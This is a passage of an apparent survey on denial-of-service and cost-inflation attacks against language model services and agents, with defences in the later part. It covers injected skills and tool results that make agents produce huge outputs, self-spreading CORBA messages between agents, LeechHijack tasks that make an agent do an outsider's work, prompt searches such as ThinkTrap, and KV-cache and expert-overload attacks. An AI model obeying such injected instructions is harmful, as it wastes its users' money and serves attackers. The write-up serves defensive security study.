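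| Mistral Large | 127 | 61,354 | 483 | 91% → 81% |
| Llama 70B, DeepSeek version | 197 | 65,546 | 333 | 87% → 79% |
| Seed 32B | 1,298 | 85,037 | 66 | 90% → 84% |

The often-quoted factor of 658 is a ratio of output tokens, although the paper calls it "cost per query". It comes from Mistral Large on the other test set, BFCL, where an ordinary task took only 87 tokens. Seed 32B had the smallest factor in the table but produced the most tokens.

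With 25 requests running at once on eight Nvidia H200 chips, the attack also raised energy use by a factor of 100 to 560. The KV cache normally took up less than 1% of the memory available for it, but under attack it peaked at 35 to 74%. Other people's requests on the same machine ran at about half their normal speed, so the attack can slow a service down as well as raise its costs.

The attack stayed within the cap of 16,384 tokens per reply. A chain of $n$ replies, each capped at $M$ tokens, can still contain up to $nM$ tokens. The tests seem to have allowed six tool calls, or about 98,000 tokens, and the average token counts across both test sets ranged from 58% to 92% of that. A lower cap would shorten each reply, but bounding the total requires a limit on the whole run.

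The token counts also leave out the input the model processes. If Llama's 81,830 tokens were spread evenly over six calls and stayed in the context, the model would also have processed a total of about 205,000 tokens of its own earlier lists by the end of the sixth call.

### The same trick on a working agent

Zhou and colleagues ran their tests in a simulator with fixed tool results. In *Clawdrain*, Dong, Lu and colleagues (2026) tried nearly the same procedure on a full installation of OpenClaw, an open-source agent that can run programs on its user's computer. They hid the instructions in a "skill", a downloadable package of instructions and code that teaches the agent a new task. This table gives the results for the strongest version.

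| Model | Input tokens, ordinary → attacked | Output tokens, ordinary → attacked | Cost, ordinary → attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13,337 → 218,697 | 267 → 1,273 | $0.02 → $0.29 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 54,011 → 154,844 | 719 → 3,667 | $0.008 → $0.023 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 60,593 → 310,394 | 343 → 5,333 | $0.19 → $1.01 |

Input grew 3- to 16-fold, and no model came close to writing 60,000 tokens. Gemini and DeepSeek wrote a short script to produce the list. Claude used up tokens on trial and error and did not return the expected result.

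Most of the remaining cost came from processing the context again with each call. OpenClaw sends the instructions for every enabled skill with every call, so even an ordinary request took 13,000 to 61,000 input tokens. In the attacked runs, 91 to 95% of the input was cached, but Dong, Lu and colleagues charged all of it at the full price, so their dollar figures are upper limits. They compared the attacked runs with a typical request rather than the same task without the malicious skill, so the factors are also approximate.

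The gap between *Beyond Max Tokens* and *Clawdrain* suggests that an agent with a programming tool can avoid much of the pointless writing, but not the extra calls. *OverServe* (Yu, Mamo and colleagues, 2026) relies on extra calls alone. In its scenario, a customer of a business service adds a tool that reports whether a background process has finished, and asks the agent to confirm that it has. The tool truthfully reports "pending" as long as new updates keep arriving, so the agent keeps checking. In all three attempts at one test, the number of calls rose from 5 to the run's limit of 200. The largest increase in any of the selected tasks was 94-fold. The customer pays a flat subscription, so the extra calls cost the provider money.

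Other attacks lengthen the reasoning at each step. *OTora* reports up to 10 times as many reasoning tokens in agents that shop, handle email or operate a computer, with almost no loss of accuracy. Chen and colleagues describe the Sponge Tool Attack, which rewrites the user's prompt so that the agent reasons at length. According to Yu and colleagues, this attack needs only the ability to send queries and preserves the meaning of the task.

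### Files that fill memory and disk

An oversized tool result can do damage before the model reads any of it, because the agent's software has to store it first. *Autonomy Comes with Costs* (Luo, Dai et al., USENIX Security 2026) presents AgentDoS, a program that searches agent software for such weaknesses.

AgentDoS first searches the code for operations that store data and works out whether the software deletes that data after one exchange, at the end of the session or never. A language model then writes requests that should trigger these operations. AgentDoS runs the requests, measures how much memory or disk space they use, and varies the most promising ones until the agent stops responding.

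If the software clears its memory after every exchange, an attacker has to exhaust it with a single request, but if it never deletes anything, the attacker can spread the attack over as many requests as necessary. One agent in the study allowed about ten exchanges per session and stopped each download after 30 seconds, or roughly 300 MB. But it kept the files forever, and anyone could open a new session. At one such download per session, 34 sessions would fill a 10 GB disk, the default size in the tests.

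Luo and colleagues found 36 previously unknown flaws in 16 of 20 popular open-source agents. Fifteen of the flaws now have entries in CVE, the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities. The search cost about $44 per agent in model fees. The researchers gave each agent only the minimum hardware it needed, so exhausting a larger machine would take longer.

These attacks exhaust the computer that runs the agent and may use few tokens. In one case, the software kept the whole chat history in memory but did not send it to the model, so the model's context limit never stopped the history from growing.

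### Runaway loops without an attacker

Error messages normally help an agent correct its mistake and try again. But if nothing limits the number of attempts, an error that never goes away can keep the agent running indefinitely. *When Agents Do Not Stop* (Hou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) calls this an infinite agentic loop, meaning a cycle of model calls, tool calls or messages between agents with no effective limit to end it.

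They wrote a program that looks for such cycles in source code and ran it on 6,549 agent projects. It raised 74 alerts, and manual checks confirmed 68 of them, in 47 projects. Unlimited retries were the most common (17 cases), followed by repeated tool calls (16) and conversations between agents with no maximum number of turns (14). In 19 cases the context also grew with every round, so each attempt would use more tokens than the last.

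One project asks a model for a plan and repeats the request until the answer has the right format. The code ignores the format error and sets no maximum number of attempts. Another, an Nvidia template for a virtual assistant, responds to an empty answer by adding a request for a real one and calling the model again. In both, the loop ends only if the model produces a usable answer. Popular frameworks for building agents can limit the number of steps, but developers leave these limits out, switch them off or apply them to the wrong part of the program.

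Only 0.7% of the projects had a confirmed flaw, but the true share is probably higher. Alerts from two other methods led Hou and colleagues to seven cases that their program had missed. The program also can't find agents that loop because of a bad decision rather than a flaw visible in the code.

No attacker is necessary for any of this. A model that keeps making the same formatting mistake is enough. An attacker can exploit the same flaw by supplying a document or tool response that always causes the error. The two cases may look identical in a log at first. An accidental loop may end when a broken service recovers, whereas an attacker can keep the error in place. (Tarpits use the same weakness against hostile agents.)

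Reports of accidents rarely include the financial cost. Hou and colleagues cite blog posts and bug reports from real use, including a 2024 report of an endless loop in CrewAI, a framework in which agents can delegate work to one another, but give no billing figures. Their own 68 cases show behavior that the code allows rather than recorded incidents. The survey by Zhang and colleagues describes another kind of accident, in which agents that operate a computer start background processes with no clear end and leave them running.

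At $3 per million input tokens, the rate behind Dong, Lu and colleagues' figures for Claude Sonnet 4.6, the 10.95 million tokens in the 200-call example would cost about $33, or less than $4 if cached input were 90% cheaper. A single runaway task of this size is a minor expense, but the bill becomes serious when a loop runs unattended for days or when many copies of an agent have the same flaw.

### Messages that spread between agents

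When several agents work together, one agent's output becomes another's input, and a harmful instruction can travel with it. Zhou, Li and colleagues (2025), in *CORBA*, designed a message that makes an agent repeat it and pass it on. If $a_i(P)$ is what agent $i$ returns after reading message $P$, the attack aims for

$$a_i(P) = P$$

for every agent the message can reach. Each agent sends the message back to itself, which keeps it occupied, and to its neighbours, which spreads it. The researchers count an agent as blocked if it does nothing else from then on.

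The experiments used groups of 3, 5 and 10 agents in two open-source frameworks, AutoGen and Camel, with four commercial models. In groups of 10, where all agents could see the shared conversation, the message blocked between 30% and 92% of them on average. A simpler instruction, which told agents to repeat an action and tell the others to do the same, blocked 31% to 64%. It did better than the message in 8 of the 24 combinations of framework, model and group size, mostly with GPT-3.5.

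CORBA had a clearer advantage over the simple instruction when agents could send messages only to certain others, for example in a chain or a ring. It blocked 57 to 98% of the agents, compared with 32 to 82% for the simple instruction, and reached its peak after about four to eight rounds. It was most effective in a star, where one central agent connects all the others.

The study measured blocked agents but not token use or spending. The models also date from 2023 to early 2025, so the percentages are weak evidence of how current models would respond.

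### Doing a stranger's work

*LeechHijack* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that uses the agent's computation for the attacker's own tasks, whereas the attacks so far only waste it. A malicious tool answers a legitimate call but adds a task to its response. The agent works on this task as well as the user's, and the user sees a normal answer while paying for both.

Unit 42, the threat research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found a more direct attack through MCP's sampling feature, which lets a tool server request text from the user's model. A malicious server can use sampling to run unrelated work on the user's quota.

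Such an attack can be worthwhile even if the victim loses little, because the attacker gains something of value. The attacker also doesn't need to steal a password or key. *Beyond Direct Access* (2026) points out that an agent may refuse to reveal an access key but still use it to carry out an outsider's request.

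## Whether these attacks threaten AI services

A long answer harms a service only if other customers wait for it or the wrong person pays for it. Whether either happens depends more on how the operator divides its machines among customers and bills them than on the model.

### One slow request in a queue

Suppose a server handles one request at a time, in order of arrival, and requests arrive at random moments at an average rate $\lambda$. Queueing theory gives the mean time a request waits before the server starts on it:

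$$W = \frac{\lambda\, E[S^2]}{2(1-\rho)}$$

$S$ is the time a request takes to serve, $E[S^2]$ is the average of its square, and $\rho = \lambda E[S]$ is the share of time the server is busy. The square appears because a request's length affects both how likely it is to delay another request and how long that delay lasts. A request that takes 100 units of time is 100 times as likely as a one-unit request to be running when another request arrives, and the new request then waits about 100 times as long for it to finish.

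If every request takes one unit and the server is busy half the time, the mean wait is 0.5 units. If 0.5% of the requests take 100 units instead, the average service time rises only to about 1.5 units and the server is busy 75% of the time. But the mean squared service time, $E[S^2]$, rises from 1 to 51, and the mean wait rises to about 50 units, 100 times as long as before. A server 1.5 times as fast would again be busy about half the time, but the mean wait would still be about 11 units.

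Servers for language models avoid most of this delay by interleaving the requests of many users, a technique called continuous batching. In the ideal case, where all requests share the server equally, a request that needs $S$ units takes $S/(1-\rho)$ on average, with no squared term. In the example, adding the long requests raises the average time for a one-unit request from 2 units to about 4, compared with an increase from 1.5 to about 51 in the simple queue.

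An operator can also keep a separate pool of machines for long requests, so that short ones never queue behind them. Nobody knows in advance how long an answer will be, so the server may have to move a request to that pool once its answer passes a certain length. Adding servers also helps, because a long request blocks only one of them, but the operator pays for the extra machines.

### When sharing stops working

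In *Rethinking Latency Denial-of-Service*, Wang, Fan and colleagues (2026) measured how much protection continuous batching gives. They ran Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on one 48 GB card with vLLM, a widely used server program, and let it process 16 requests at a time. Between half and three-quarters of the requests were repetition prompts from LoopLLM. Other users waited only 3 to 5.7% longer for their first token and about 7% longer for each later token. An attacking request holds one of the 16 places for a long time, but requests in the other places keep finishing and making room for new ones. Wang and colleagues conclude that most published latency attacks mainly slow down the attacker's own requests.

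This protection depends on free memory. vLLM admits waiting requests in order, so if the first needs more room in the KV cache than is available, every request behind it waits too, even those that would fit. If the running requests outgrow the memory, the server has to evict one and later either copy its cache back or recompute it. Recomputation time grows roughly with the square of the text's length.

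Wang and colleagues' Fill and Squeeze attack causes both problems. It uses long answers to fill the cache and shorter ones to keep it at the limit. Other users then waited 75 to 742 times as long as normal for their first token, and the attack cost 30 to 40% less than earlier ones. The attacker can't see the server's memory but can estimate how full it is from the pauses between tokens in the answers it receives, because the server reads all users' caches at every step.

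The card in the first test had room for a cache of very roughly 180,000 tokens, so six answers of 30,000 tokens would fill it. A large provider has thousands of such machines and decides where each request goes, so an attacker would find it hard to fill any particular machine and keep it full. A company with a single server can't send requests elsewhere when that server is full.

### ThinkTrap

In *ThinkTrap*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2025) tried to take down a whole service while sending at most 10 requests per minute, a limit they describe as common among commercial providers. Their attack uses only queries to search for a 20-token prompt that makes the answer as long as possible.

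Tokens can't change gradually, but inside a model each one corresponds to a list of numbers, often about 4,000 of them, that can. Twenty tokens would mean searching through some 80,000 numbers. ThinkTrap searches through only 20, the entries of a vector $z$, and expands them with a fixed random matrix $A$:

$$E = Az$$

The method then splits $E$ into 20 lists and replaces each with the closest token in an open model's vocabulary, because the attacker can't see the target's. It sends the resulting text to the target and counts the tokens in the answer. An evolutionary algorithm draws a group of vectors at random, keeps those that produced the longest answers and draws the next group from near them.

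Li and colleagues tested this on eight models with answers capped at 4,096 tokens. For four of them, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1, a search using 10,000 tokens found a prompt whose answer reached the cap. The others needed up to 100,000 tokens. The examples in the paper cost between $0.02 and $0.44.

These low costs are less impressive than they look. An answer of 4,096 tokens is not extreme for a reasoning model, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro later averaged 3,267 on expert-level questions without any attack. A budget of 10,000 tokens covers only two answers at the cap, or 20 of 500 tokens, so the search can't have compared many prompts. Perhaps a good share of gibberish prompts lead to long answers without any search. Li and colleagues compared ThinkTrap with four other attacks but not with random strings, which would have shown whether this is true.

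For ethical reasons, the researchers tested the attack on their own server rather than on a commercial service. The server had four Nvidia RTX 2080 Ti cards, gaming hardware released in 2018, and ran an 8-billion-parameter model that could give answers of up to 32,768 tokens. They sent 100 prepared prompts at 10 per minute. Each prompt kept the server busy for about four minutes, so some 40 were running before the first ones finished. After the 80th prompt, eight minutes into the attack, the memory ran out and many requests failed or timed out. The server kept answering slowly until the memory filled up again.

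According to the abstract, throughput fell to as little as 1% of normal. The introduction gives this figure for a server with 16 Ascend chips and 5 requests per minute, but the experiments section doesn't describe such a set-up.

We can learn little about a large provider from the server with the gaming cards. Its four cards have 44 GB of memory in total, and the model's parameters take up about 16 GB. A 32,768-token answer needs a 4.3 GB KV cache, so the remaining memory can hold six of these caches, while a data-centre machine with eight H100 chips could hold about 145. The server was also slow. Its speed dropped markedly even when Li and colleagues cut off every answer at 256 tokens, so ten ordinary chat questions a minute would probably have overloaded it too.

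A second test, on a server with eight 64 GB Ascend 910B data-centre chips running a 70-billion-parameter model, is more worrying. At 10 requests per minute, the service collapsed after several dozen prompts, even with a detector for repetitive text. This is plausible, since the memory would hold only about 35 answers of 32,768 tokens. The service survived when the scheduler moved each request to the back of the queue after 1,024 tokens. However, this slowed legitimate long answers, and Li and colleagues expect that several simultaneous attackers would overload this scheduler too.

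One account can therefore bring down one good machine if the machine's scheduler is simple. For most targets, the attacker would need to search for new prompts, because those made for the 8-billion-parameter model usually produced fewer than 800 tokens on unrelated models and worked well only on models trained on the same DeepSeek-R1 data.

For a large provider, a rough calculation is more useful than either test. A service that answers a billion queries a day with 300 tokens each generates about 208 million tokens a minute. An account that gets ten 32,768-token answers a minute adds 0.33 million, so 64 such accounts would increase the load by 10%. If ordinary answers average 2,000 tokens, as they nearly do for some reasoning models, the same increase would take more than 400 accounts. A provider can probably absorb a 10% increase, but an attacker could get that many accounts.

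### Overloading a few experts

An attacker can also slow down the model's reading of the prompt, which a cap on answer length does not prevent. *RepetitionCurse* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) demonstrates this on mixture-of-experts models, a design many current language models use. Each layer contains a set of smaller networks, called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. Operators often place the experts on different chips, and every chip then has to wait for the busiest one before the next layer can start.

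Ordinary text keeps the experts about equally busy. When a prompt repeats a single token over and over, the model represents all the copies almost identically, and the router sends them to the same few experts. If the router picks $k$ experts per token and each of $D$ chips holds $E_d$ experts, the busiest chip gets at most

$$\frac{\min(k, E_d)}{k/D}$$

times its fair share of the work. Mixtral 8x7B has eight experts per layer and uses two for each token. With one expert on each of eight chips, the maximum is 4. In a model with many small experts, the maximum can equal the number of chips, but only if all the chosen experts happen to be on the same one, and the attacker has no control over that.

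Huang and colleagues tested 13 open models on eight Nvidia A800 chips. The first token took 20 to 148% longer when all the requests in a batch were hostile, and 7 to 65% longer when half were. Mixtral and its variants slowed the most, and the two GPT-OSS models were among the least affected. The slowdown was larger on more chips. With a fully hostile batch, Qwen3-30B-A3B took 22% longer to produce its first token on eight chips and 115% longer on 32, the number DeepSeek has used to read prompts for its V3 model.

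Delays of this size would annoy users but not stop a service. They could still be expensive for a provider whose contracts promise a first token within a certain time for 99% of requests. Under attack, the share of requests that missed such a target rose from 1% to between 1.4% and 13.6%.

A batch in these tests held 16,384 tokens, so one prompt of about 8,000 tokens could fill half of it. But to fill half of every batch at a large provider, an attacker would have to send as many tokens as all the other customers combined.

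The researchers also sent normal and repetitive prompts of 20,000 tokens to eight commercially hosted models. The models took at least 1.5 to 4.7 times as long to produce a first token for the repetitive prompts. These figures measure only the attacker's wait, and uneven routing may not explain all of the extra delay. GPT-OSS-20B slowed by 20% in the local test, even when every prompt in the batch was hostile, but by a factor of at least 2.4 on the commercial service. The commercial host may have used more chips, or it may have treated the two kinds of prompt differently for another reason.

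Operators can move popular experts to separate chips, and some systems do this automatically about every ten minutes. In a simulation, a good arrangement reduced the imbalance by 37% for one model on 16 chips. It didn't help models that use only one expert per token.

### Token floods and who pays for them

A limit on the number of requests does little against token flooding, because requests differ so much in size. Wang and colleagues give Gemini 3 Pro's limits as 1 million input tokens and 65,000 output tokens. Ten requests a minute at those limits would use 10 million input tokens and 650,000 output tokens. Ten 500-token questions with 300-token answers would use 5,000 input tokens and 3,000 output tokens. OWASP lists two simple variants of the attack: sending many inputs of varying length, and repeatedly sending inputs longer than the context window.

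Price is the main obstacle for attackers where customers pay for each token. At $10 per million output tokens, the price that *ThinkTrap* lists for Gemini 2.5 Pro, an attacker using the 64 accounts in the example above would spend about $300,000 a day to increase the provider's load by 10%.

The calculation changes when the attacker doesn't pay by the token. Li and colleagues point out that outside hosts offered free access to four of their eight models. In slides for a conference talk, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) also describe flat subscriptions as giving unrestricted access. At the same $10 price, an account that gets ten answers of 32,768 tokens a minute uses $20 worth of tokens in six minutes, perhaps as much as its owner pays for a month. Most subscriptions have usage limits, which cap the loss per account, so an attacker would need many accounts.

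Some groups do have that many accounts. The News International's *ChatGPT under attack?* (2026) reported that OpenAI had found more than 15,000 accounts involved in a coordinated campaign to "distil" its model, which means using the model's answers to train a copy. Any strain on OpenAI's machines would have been a side effect, but an attacker trying to exhaust the service could organise accounts the same way.

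A company that puts a public chatbot on its website and buys the answers from a provider is in a worse position, because the provider charges it by the token and visitors pay nothing. At the price above, ten ordinary answers a minute would cost the company about $43 a day. Ten answers a minute of 32,768 tokens each would cost about $4,700 a day. The provider's defences may not react, because the attack looks like growth in a good customer's traffic.

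Stolen access also leaves the victim with the bill. In 2024, the security company Sysdig described thieves who used stolen cloud credentials to run language models, and estimated that a victim could lose more than $46,000 a day. In 2023, an intruder found an administrator's access token that Sourcegraph, a maker of coding tools, had published by mistake. The intruder raised the usage limits of other accounts so that people could use the models behind Sourcegraph's service for free. OWASP cites this incident in its entry on unbounded consumption. In both cases, the people using the models wanted the answers and had no reason to make them longer. An attacker who only wanted to do damage could run up the same bill faster by forcing longer answers.

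### Floods, surges and crafted inputs in practice

AI services go down fairly often, but the known causes are mostly ordinary ones, such as distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which use many computers to overwhelm a target with traffic. OpenAI attributed ChatGPT outages in November 2023 to traffic that looked like a DDoS attack. *AI firms under fire as DDoS attacks surge amid global scrutiny* (Solano, 2025) reports that Cloudflare, a company that filters web traffic, saw attacks on AI platforms rise by 347% in September 2025. Generative AI services were also among the main targets of the largest floods of traffic at the end of that year, according to Cloudflare's *2025 Q4 DDoS threat report*.

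The biggest floods overload the network connection and never reach a model. Cloudflare (2026) counted 935 attacks of more than a terabit per second in the first half of 2026, across all industries. Such numbers show that people want to disrupt AI companies, but not that anyone uses the methods in the research papers.

Real demand can have the same effect as an attack, and the two are hard to tell apart from outside. Zhang and colleagues attributed DeepSeek's trouble in January 2025 to real demand. DeepSeek itself reported "large-scale malicious attacks" that month and temporarily restricted new registrations, but did not say what kind of attacks they were. The two explanations may both be right, since a little extra traffic can make a service fail when it is already at capacity.

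Many outages happen without an attack or unusual demand. On September 3, 2026, ChatGPT, Claude and Grok all failed at around the same time. According to Xinhua's *Major U.S. AI platforms hit by near-simultaneous outages* (2026), OpenAI blamed a routing error, Anthropic an infrastructure problem, and SpaceXAI an outage at its computing centre in Memphis. Nobody had confirmed a common cause.

There is no known public case in which crafted inputs took down a commercial AI service or caused a large, documented loss. This is only weak evidence that such attacks don't happen, because a malicious request can look like a customer's difficult question in a log, and a company that notices an unusual bill has little reason to publish it. But the attacks might be rare because criminals can make money by selling stolen access or demanding payment to stop an ordinary flood of traffic, and neither requires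 searching for prompts that make a model produce needlessly long answers.

Security practitioners take the risk more seriously than the public record would suggest. Unbounded consumption ranks sixth in OWASP's latest list, according to Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026). A vote among practitioners determined three-quarters of the ranking, and data from 7,714 incidents in public vulnerability databases determined the rest. Of those incidents, 6,639 had enough detail to classify. The new entry puts less emphasis on outages and more on attackers who can trigger expensive computation while spending little themselves, through crafted prompts, stolen credentials or manipulated workflows. It recommends controls that count tokens and money as well as requests.

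The rank doesn't show how common crafted inputs are, because the category also includes stolen access and the copying of models. *Shifting from Injection to Interaction* (Singh, Abuadbba and colleagues, 2026) matches the 2025 entry to uncontrolled resource use and excessive repetition, two weaknesses long known to software engineers. That fits the incidents so far, most of which could have happened to any expensive online service.

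### Who is most at risk

For large providers, the risk of a complete outage from crafted inputs is low because they have many machines, interleave requests, and can block accounts. The risk of wasted money is moderate, mainly on free tiers and flat subscriptions. A provider already short of chips would also have to turn customers away sooner. A state or another well-funded attacker with thousands of accounts could do more, though it might find an ordinary flooding attack easier.

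Small companies that run a public chatbot or agent on someone else's model face a high risk to their budget if they set no spending limit. The attack needs no special skill, since a visitor can just ask for very long answers. A runaway agent can cause the same bill by accident. Outages are less likely unless the company's account hits a limit, which stops the chatbot for everyone.

Self-hosted models that are open to the public have the highest risk of an outage. The tests of the ThinkTrap and Fill and Squeeze attacks resemble this situation most closely, with one machine, a known open model that the attacker can study on their own computer, and perhaps default settings. A server that only trusted employees can reach is much safer, but an attack can still arrive in a document or tool output from outside that the model reads.

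Battery-powered devices are at low risk for now, since the increases measured on phones were small and inconsistent. Delays are more dangerous in vehicles and robots, which can't wait for a late result or shift work to a second chip. Zhang and colleagues list attacks that slow down the processing of laser scans and of sensor data shared between cars. Such attacks seem unlikely, since the attacker usually needs detailed knowledge of the system and a way to alter what its sensors record, but a single success could injure someone.

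## Caps, budgets and detectors

Shumailov and colleagues proposed a simple defence against sponge examples. Before deploying a model, the operator runs ordinary inputs through it, measures the time or energy each one takes and sets a cut-off above the normal range. An input that reaches the cut-off gets an error message instead of an answer.

A cut-off is powerful because the wait in a simple queue depends on the square of the service time. In the earlier example, 0.5% of requests took 100 units of time, the rest took one, and the mean wait was about 50 units. Stopping the long requests early changes the wait as follows:

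| Cut-off, in units | Mean wait |
|---|---|
| None | 50 |
| 50 | 8.9 |
| 20 | 1.7 |
| 10 | 0.8 |
| No long requests at all | 0.5 |

Cutting the longest requests in half removes more than four-fifths of the wait, and a cut-off at 10 units removes nearly all of it.

### What a cut-off costs honest users

Some long requests in real traffic come from honest users. Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025) report in *Breaking the Loop* that more than 99.7% of the answers in ShareGPT, a collection of real chatbot conversations, were shorter than 2,000 tokens. A cap of 2,000 tokens would cut off at most 0.3% of them, but at that rate a service with a billion queries a day would cut off up to 3 million honest users' answers daily. If one request in a thousand were an attack, up to three-quarters of the answers cut off would belong to honest users.

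ShareGPT also dates from the early days of ChatGPT. GPT-5's normal answers averaged nearly 2,000 tokens in tests by Feiglin and colleagues, so a 2,000-token cap would now cut off a good share of normal answers. An operator has to repeat the profiling whenever the model or its users change.

Limits in seconds, unlike token limits, also depend on the machine and its load. Shumailov and colleagues sometimes found tenfold differences in energy and latency between two servers with similar configurations, so a time limit that suits one machine may be wrong for another. On a shared server, an attack slows everyone's requests, so a time limit may start rejecting ordinary ones.

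An error message is an adequate response if the attacker only wants to drain a battery, but it doesn't help a car that needs to know what is in front of it. For such systems, Shumailov and colleagues recommend designing for the worst case and adding a fallback, such as slowing to a stop in the lane while alerting the driver.

### Caps on answers and reasoning

Most language model services already cut off output at a token cap. The cap takes effect only when the output reaches it, so the operator still pays for every token up to that point. Caps can be high. In their tests of agents, Chen and colleagues allowed 16,000 tokens per reply for a Qwen model and 32,000 for a DeepSeek model. If reasoning counts towards the cap, a model may reach it before writing any answer, as happened under Chatter Attack. An operator can instead cap reasoning separately and, when the model reaches that cap, make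 it answer with what it has so far.

Some subtler methods of shortening reasoning give harder questions a larger token budget, and others stop the reasoning once the model's confidence in its answer is high enough. Zhang and colleagues point out in their survey that most of these methods are meant to save money on ordinary questions, not to withstand an attacker. A budget that grows with the apparent difficulty of a question could even help an attacker who plants a hard decoy problem.

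### Counting tokens and sharing the server

A cap on each answer doesn't stop an attacker from asking for another one. A limit of 20,000 tokens a minute per account would still allow ten 2,000-token answers a minute, but an attacker would then need about 1,040 accounts to raise a large provider's load by 10%, instead of the 64 in the earlier calculation.

Token limits are harder to apply than request limits because nobody knows an answer's length in advance. The server can count tokens as the model generates them and cut the answer off mid-sentence when it reaches the limit. Or it can reserve the maximum length at the start and return the unused tokens afterward, but then it will reject some requests that would have fit within the limit.

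Fixed limits also hold customers back when the server has spare capacity. Fair scheduling avoids this by restricting heavy users only when others are waiting. *Fairness in Serving Large Language Models* (2024) describes a scheduler called the Virtual Token Counter, which keeps a running total of the service each customer has received and gives priority to the customer with the lowest total. It updates the totals with every new token, so it doesn't have to predict the length of an answer. When a customer returns after a quiet period, the scheduler raises that customer's total, because a very low total could let them take over the server.

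If 99 honest customers and one attacker all have requests waiting, the attacker gets about 1% of the service, however long the answers are. Nobody is falsely accused, although an honest customer with a big job has to wait longer. But an attacker with 100 accounts would get about half of the service. A scheduler that only chooses which request to start next also can't take back memory from requests already running, and memory is what the Fill and Squeeze attack exhausts.

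Tokens are an imperfect measure of what a customer uses. Twenty answers of 500 tokens and one answer of 10,000 have the same total, but if the prompts are short, the long answer needs about 20 times as many reads from the KV cache as the twenty short ones combined. *Equinox* (2025) therefore proposes two counters per customer, one for the service the user experiences and one for the resources the operator uses. The scheduler then has to estimate quantities that can't be measured until the answer is complete.

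### Detecting loops inside the model

A detector can stop a runaway answer long before it reaches the cap. Many services discourage repetition by lowering the probability of tokens that have already appeared, but Yu and colleagues could still trigger loops under the default settings. They looked for a better signal inside the model and found that its internal state also repeats during a loop.

For each token, their program, RecurrentDetector, records which of the model's neurons are active. It then computes the similarity between tokens $i$ and $j$:

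$$S_{ij} = \frac{\text{number of neurons in the same state at both tokens}}{\text{total number of neurons}}$$

For every token, the detector records the highest similarity to any other token in the text. This value stayed around 0.85 in normal answers and rose above 0.95 in loops, even when details such as file names changed between repetitions. A small neural network uses these values to determine whether to stop the answer. It first runs after about 400 tokens, by which point 78% of the ShareGPT answers had ended, and runs again after each new token. Each check takes 0.36 milliseconds, far less time than a large model usually takes to generate a token.

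| Model | Loops caught | Normal answers flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 100% | 2.3% |
| Llama 3 8B | 99% | 1.6% |
| Vicuna 13B | 97% | 3.8% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 92% | 5.2% |
| Llama 2 7B | 60% | 2.7% |
| Llama 2 13B | 50% | 0% |
| Average | 83% | 2.6% |

The average accuracy of 95% is a poor guide to how reliable the detector's alarms would be in normal traffic, where attacks would be much rarer than in the test. If 1,000 of a million requests caused loops, a detector with the average error rates would stop about 830 of them and nearly 26,000 normal answers, so 97% of its alarms would be false. An operator could use such an alarm to lower a request's priority, but stopping the answer outright would mostly affect legitimate customers.

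The loops used to train and test RecurrentDetector came from the same search program, which looks for short strings of random tokens. The results are therefore weak evidence of how well it detects attacks that keep the wording varied, such as Chatter Attack. Legitimate answers with a repetitive structure, such as long tables, may also trigger it. The detector needs access to the model's internals, so a company that uses a model only through a provider's API can't install it.

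### Scoring users by what they consume

Several of the researchers behind the survey also built PD3F, which judges users by the cost of their earlier requests. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *PD3F*, start by measuring each request after it ends. One of their two indices compares its cost with that of an average honest request:

$$I_c = \frac{\lVert (T,\, G,\, L_{out}) \rVert_2}{\lVert (\bar T,\, \bar G,\, \bar L_{out}) \rVert_2}$$

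$T$ is the running time, $G$ is peak GPU use, $L_{out}$ is the number of output tokens, and the bars mark averages over honest requests. Because the formula mixes seconds, percentages and tokens, output length tends to dominate, since it is usually by far the largest number. The other index compares the request's whole profile, including memory and input length, with the usual profile. This is meant to protect honest users who send long documents.

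When both indices are abnormal, PD3F lowers the user's score $S_u$ in proportion to $I_c$, and when both are normal, it raises the score. The server handles users with high scores first. The score also sets a soft cap on the length of the user's next answer:

$$L_u = L_{min} + \frac{S_u}{S_0}\,(L_{max} - L_{min})$$

where $S_0$ is the score of a new user, $L_{max}$ the normal output cap and $L_{min}$ twice the average answer length. Once an answer passes $L_u$, the software makes the stop token more probable, especially if the text repeats itself. The model can then bring its answer to an end where a hard cap would cut it off.

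In tests with three kinds of attack, PD3F usually let honest users complete more than four times as many requests in the same time as serving requests in order of arrival, and more than twice as many as serving users in turn. But the test server handled only one request at a time, so each long answer blocked everybody. Continuous batching already prevents most of that delay, so the gain on a modern server would probably be much smaller.

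Honest requests made up between 0 and 6.6% of PD3F's alarms, with the highest shares on Mistral 7B. The paper calls this a false prediction rate, but it isn't the share of honest requests that PD3F flagged, and it would rise if attacks were rarer. With no attack under way, PD3F took between 20% less and 5% more time than serving requests in order of arrival on five of the models, but 67% more on Llama 70B, which is a large slowdown for a defence that has to run all the time.

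PD3F's greater weakness is that it learns only from completed requests. For a new user, $S_u$ equals $S_0$ and the soft cap equals the normal one, so the first attack runs to full length. Someone who opens a new account for each request never builds a bad record. *SHIELD* (Sivaroopan, Thilakarathna and colleagues, 2026) raises the same objection and adds that catching one user doesn't stop others from sending the same prompt.

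### Screening prompts with another model

SHIELD examines each prompt before it reaches the main model. It first compares the prompt's overall meaning with a database of known attacks and rejects close matches. It then searches the text for known attack strings, since a short malicious string in a long, harmless text may hardly affect the overall meaning. A separate language model, gpt-oss-20b, evaluates prompts that pass both checks, using similar attacks from the database as examples.

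The table compares SHIELD with two simpler filters on Llama 2. A perplexity filter flags text that a language model rates as improbable, and a harm filter uses a language model to classify text as harmful or not, without giving it examples. The table reports F1 scores (100 is perfect), which combine the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct.

| Attack | Perplexity filter | Harm filter | SHIELD |
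|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDoS (fluent requests with many subtasks) | 36.5 | 87.6 | 100 |
| GCG-DoS (optimised gibberish) | 96.1 | 96.9 | 99.9 |
| EOGen (short, partly meaningful strings) | 95.8 | 81.3 | 95.3 |
| RL-GOAL (strings written by a trained attacker) | 99.2 | 93.7 | 99.6 |

SHIELD's advantage over the perplexity filter comes almost entirely from fluent requests. On gibberish, the perplexity filter uses little compute and is nearly as good, and it did slightly better than SHIELD on EOGen.

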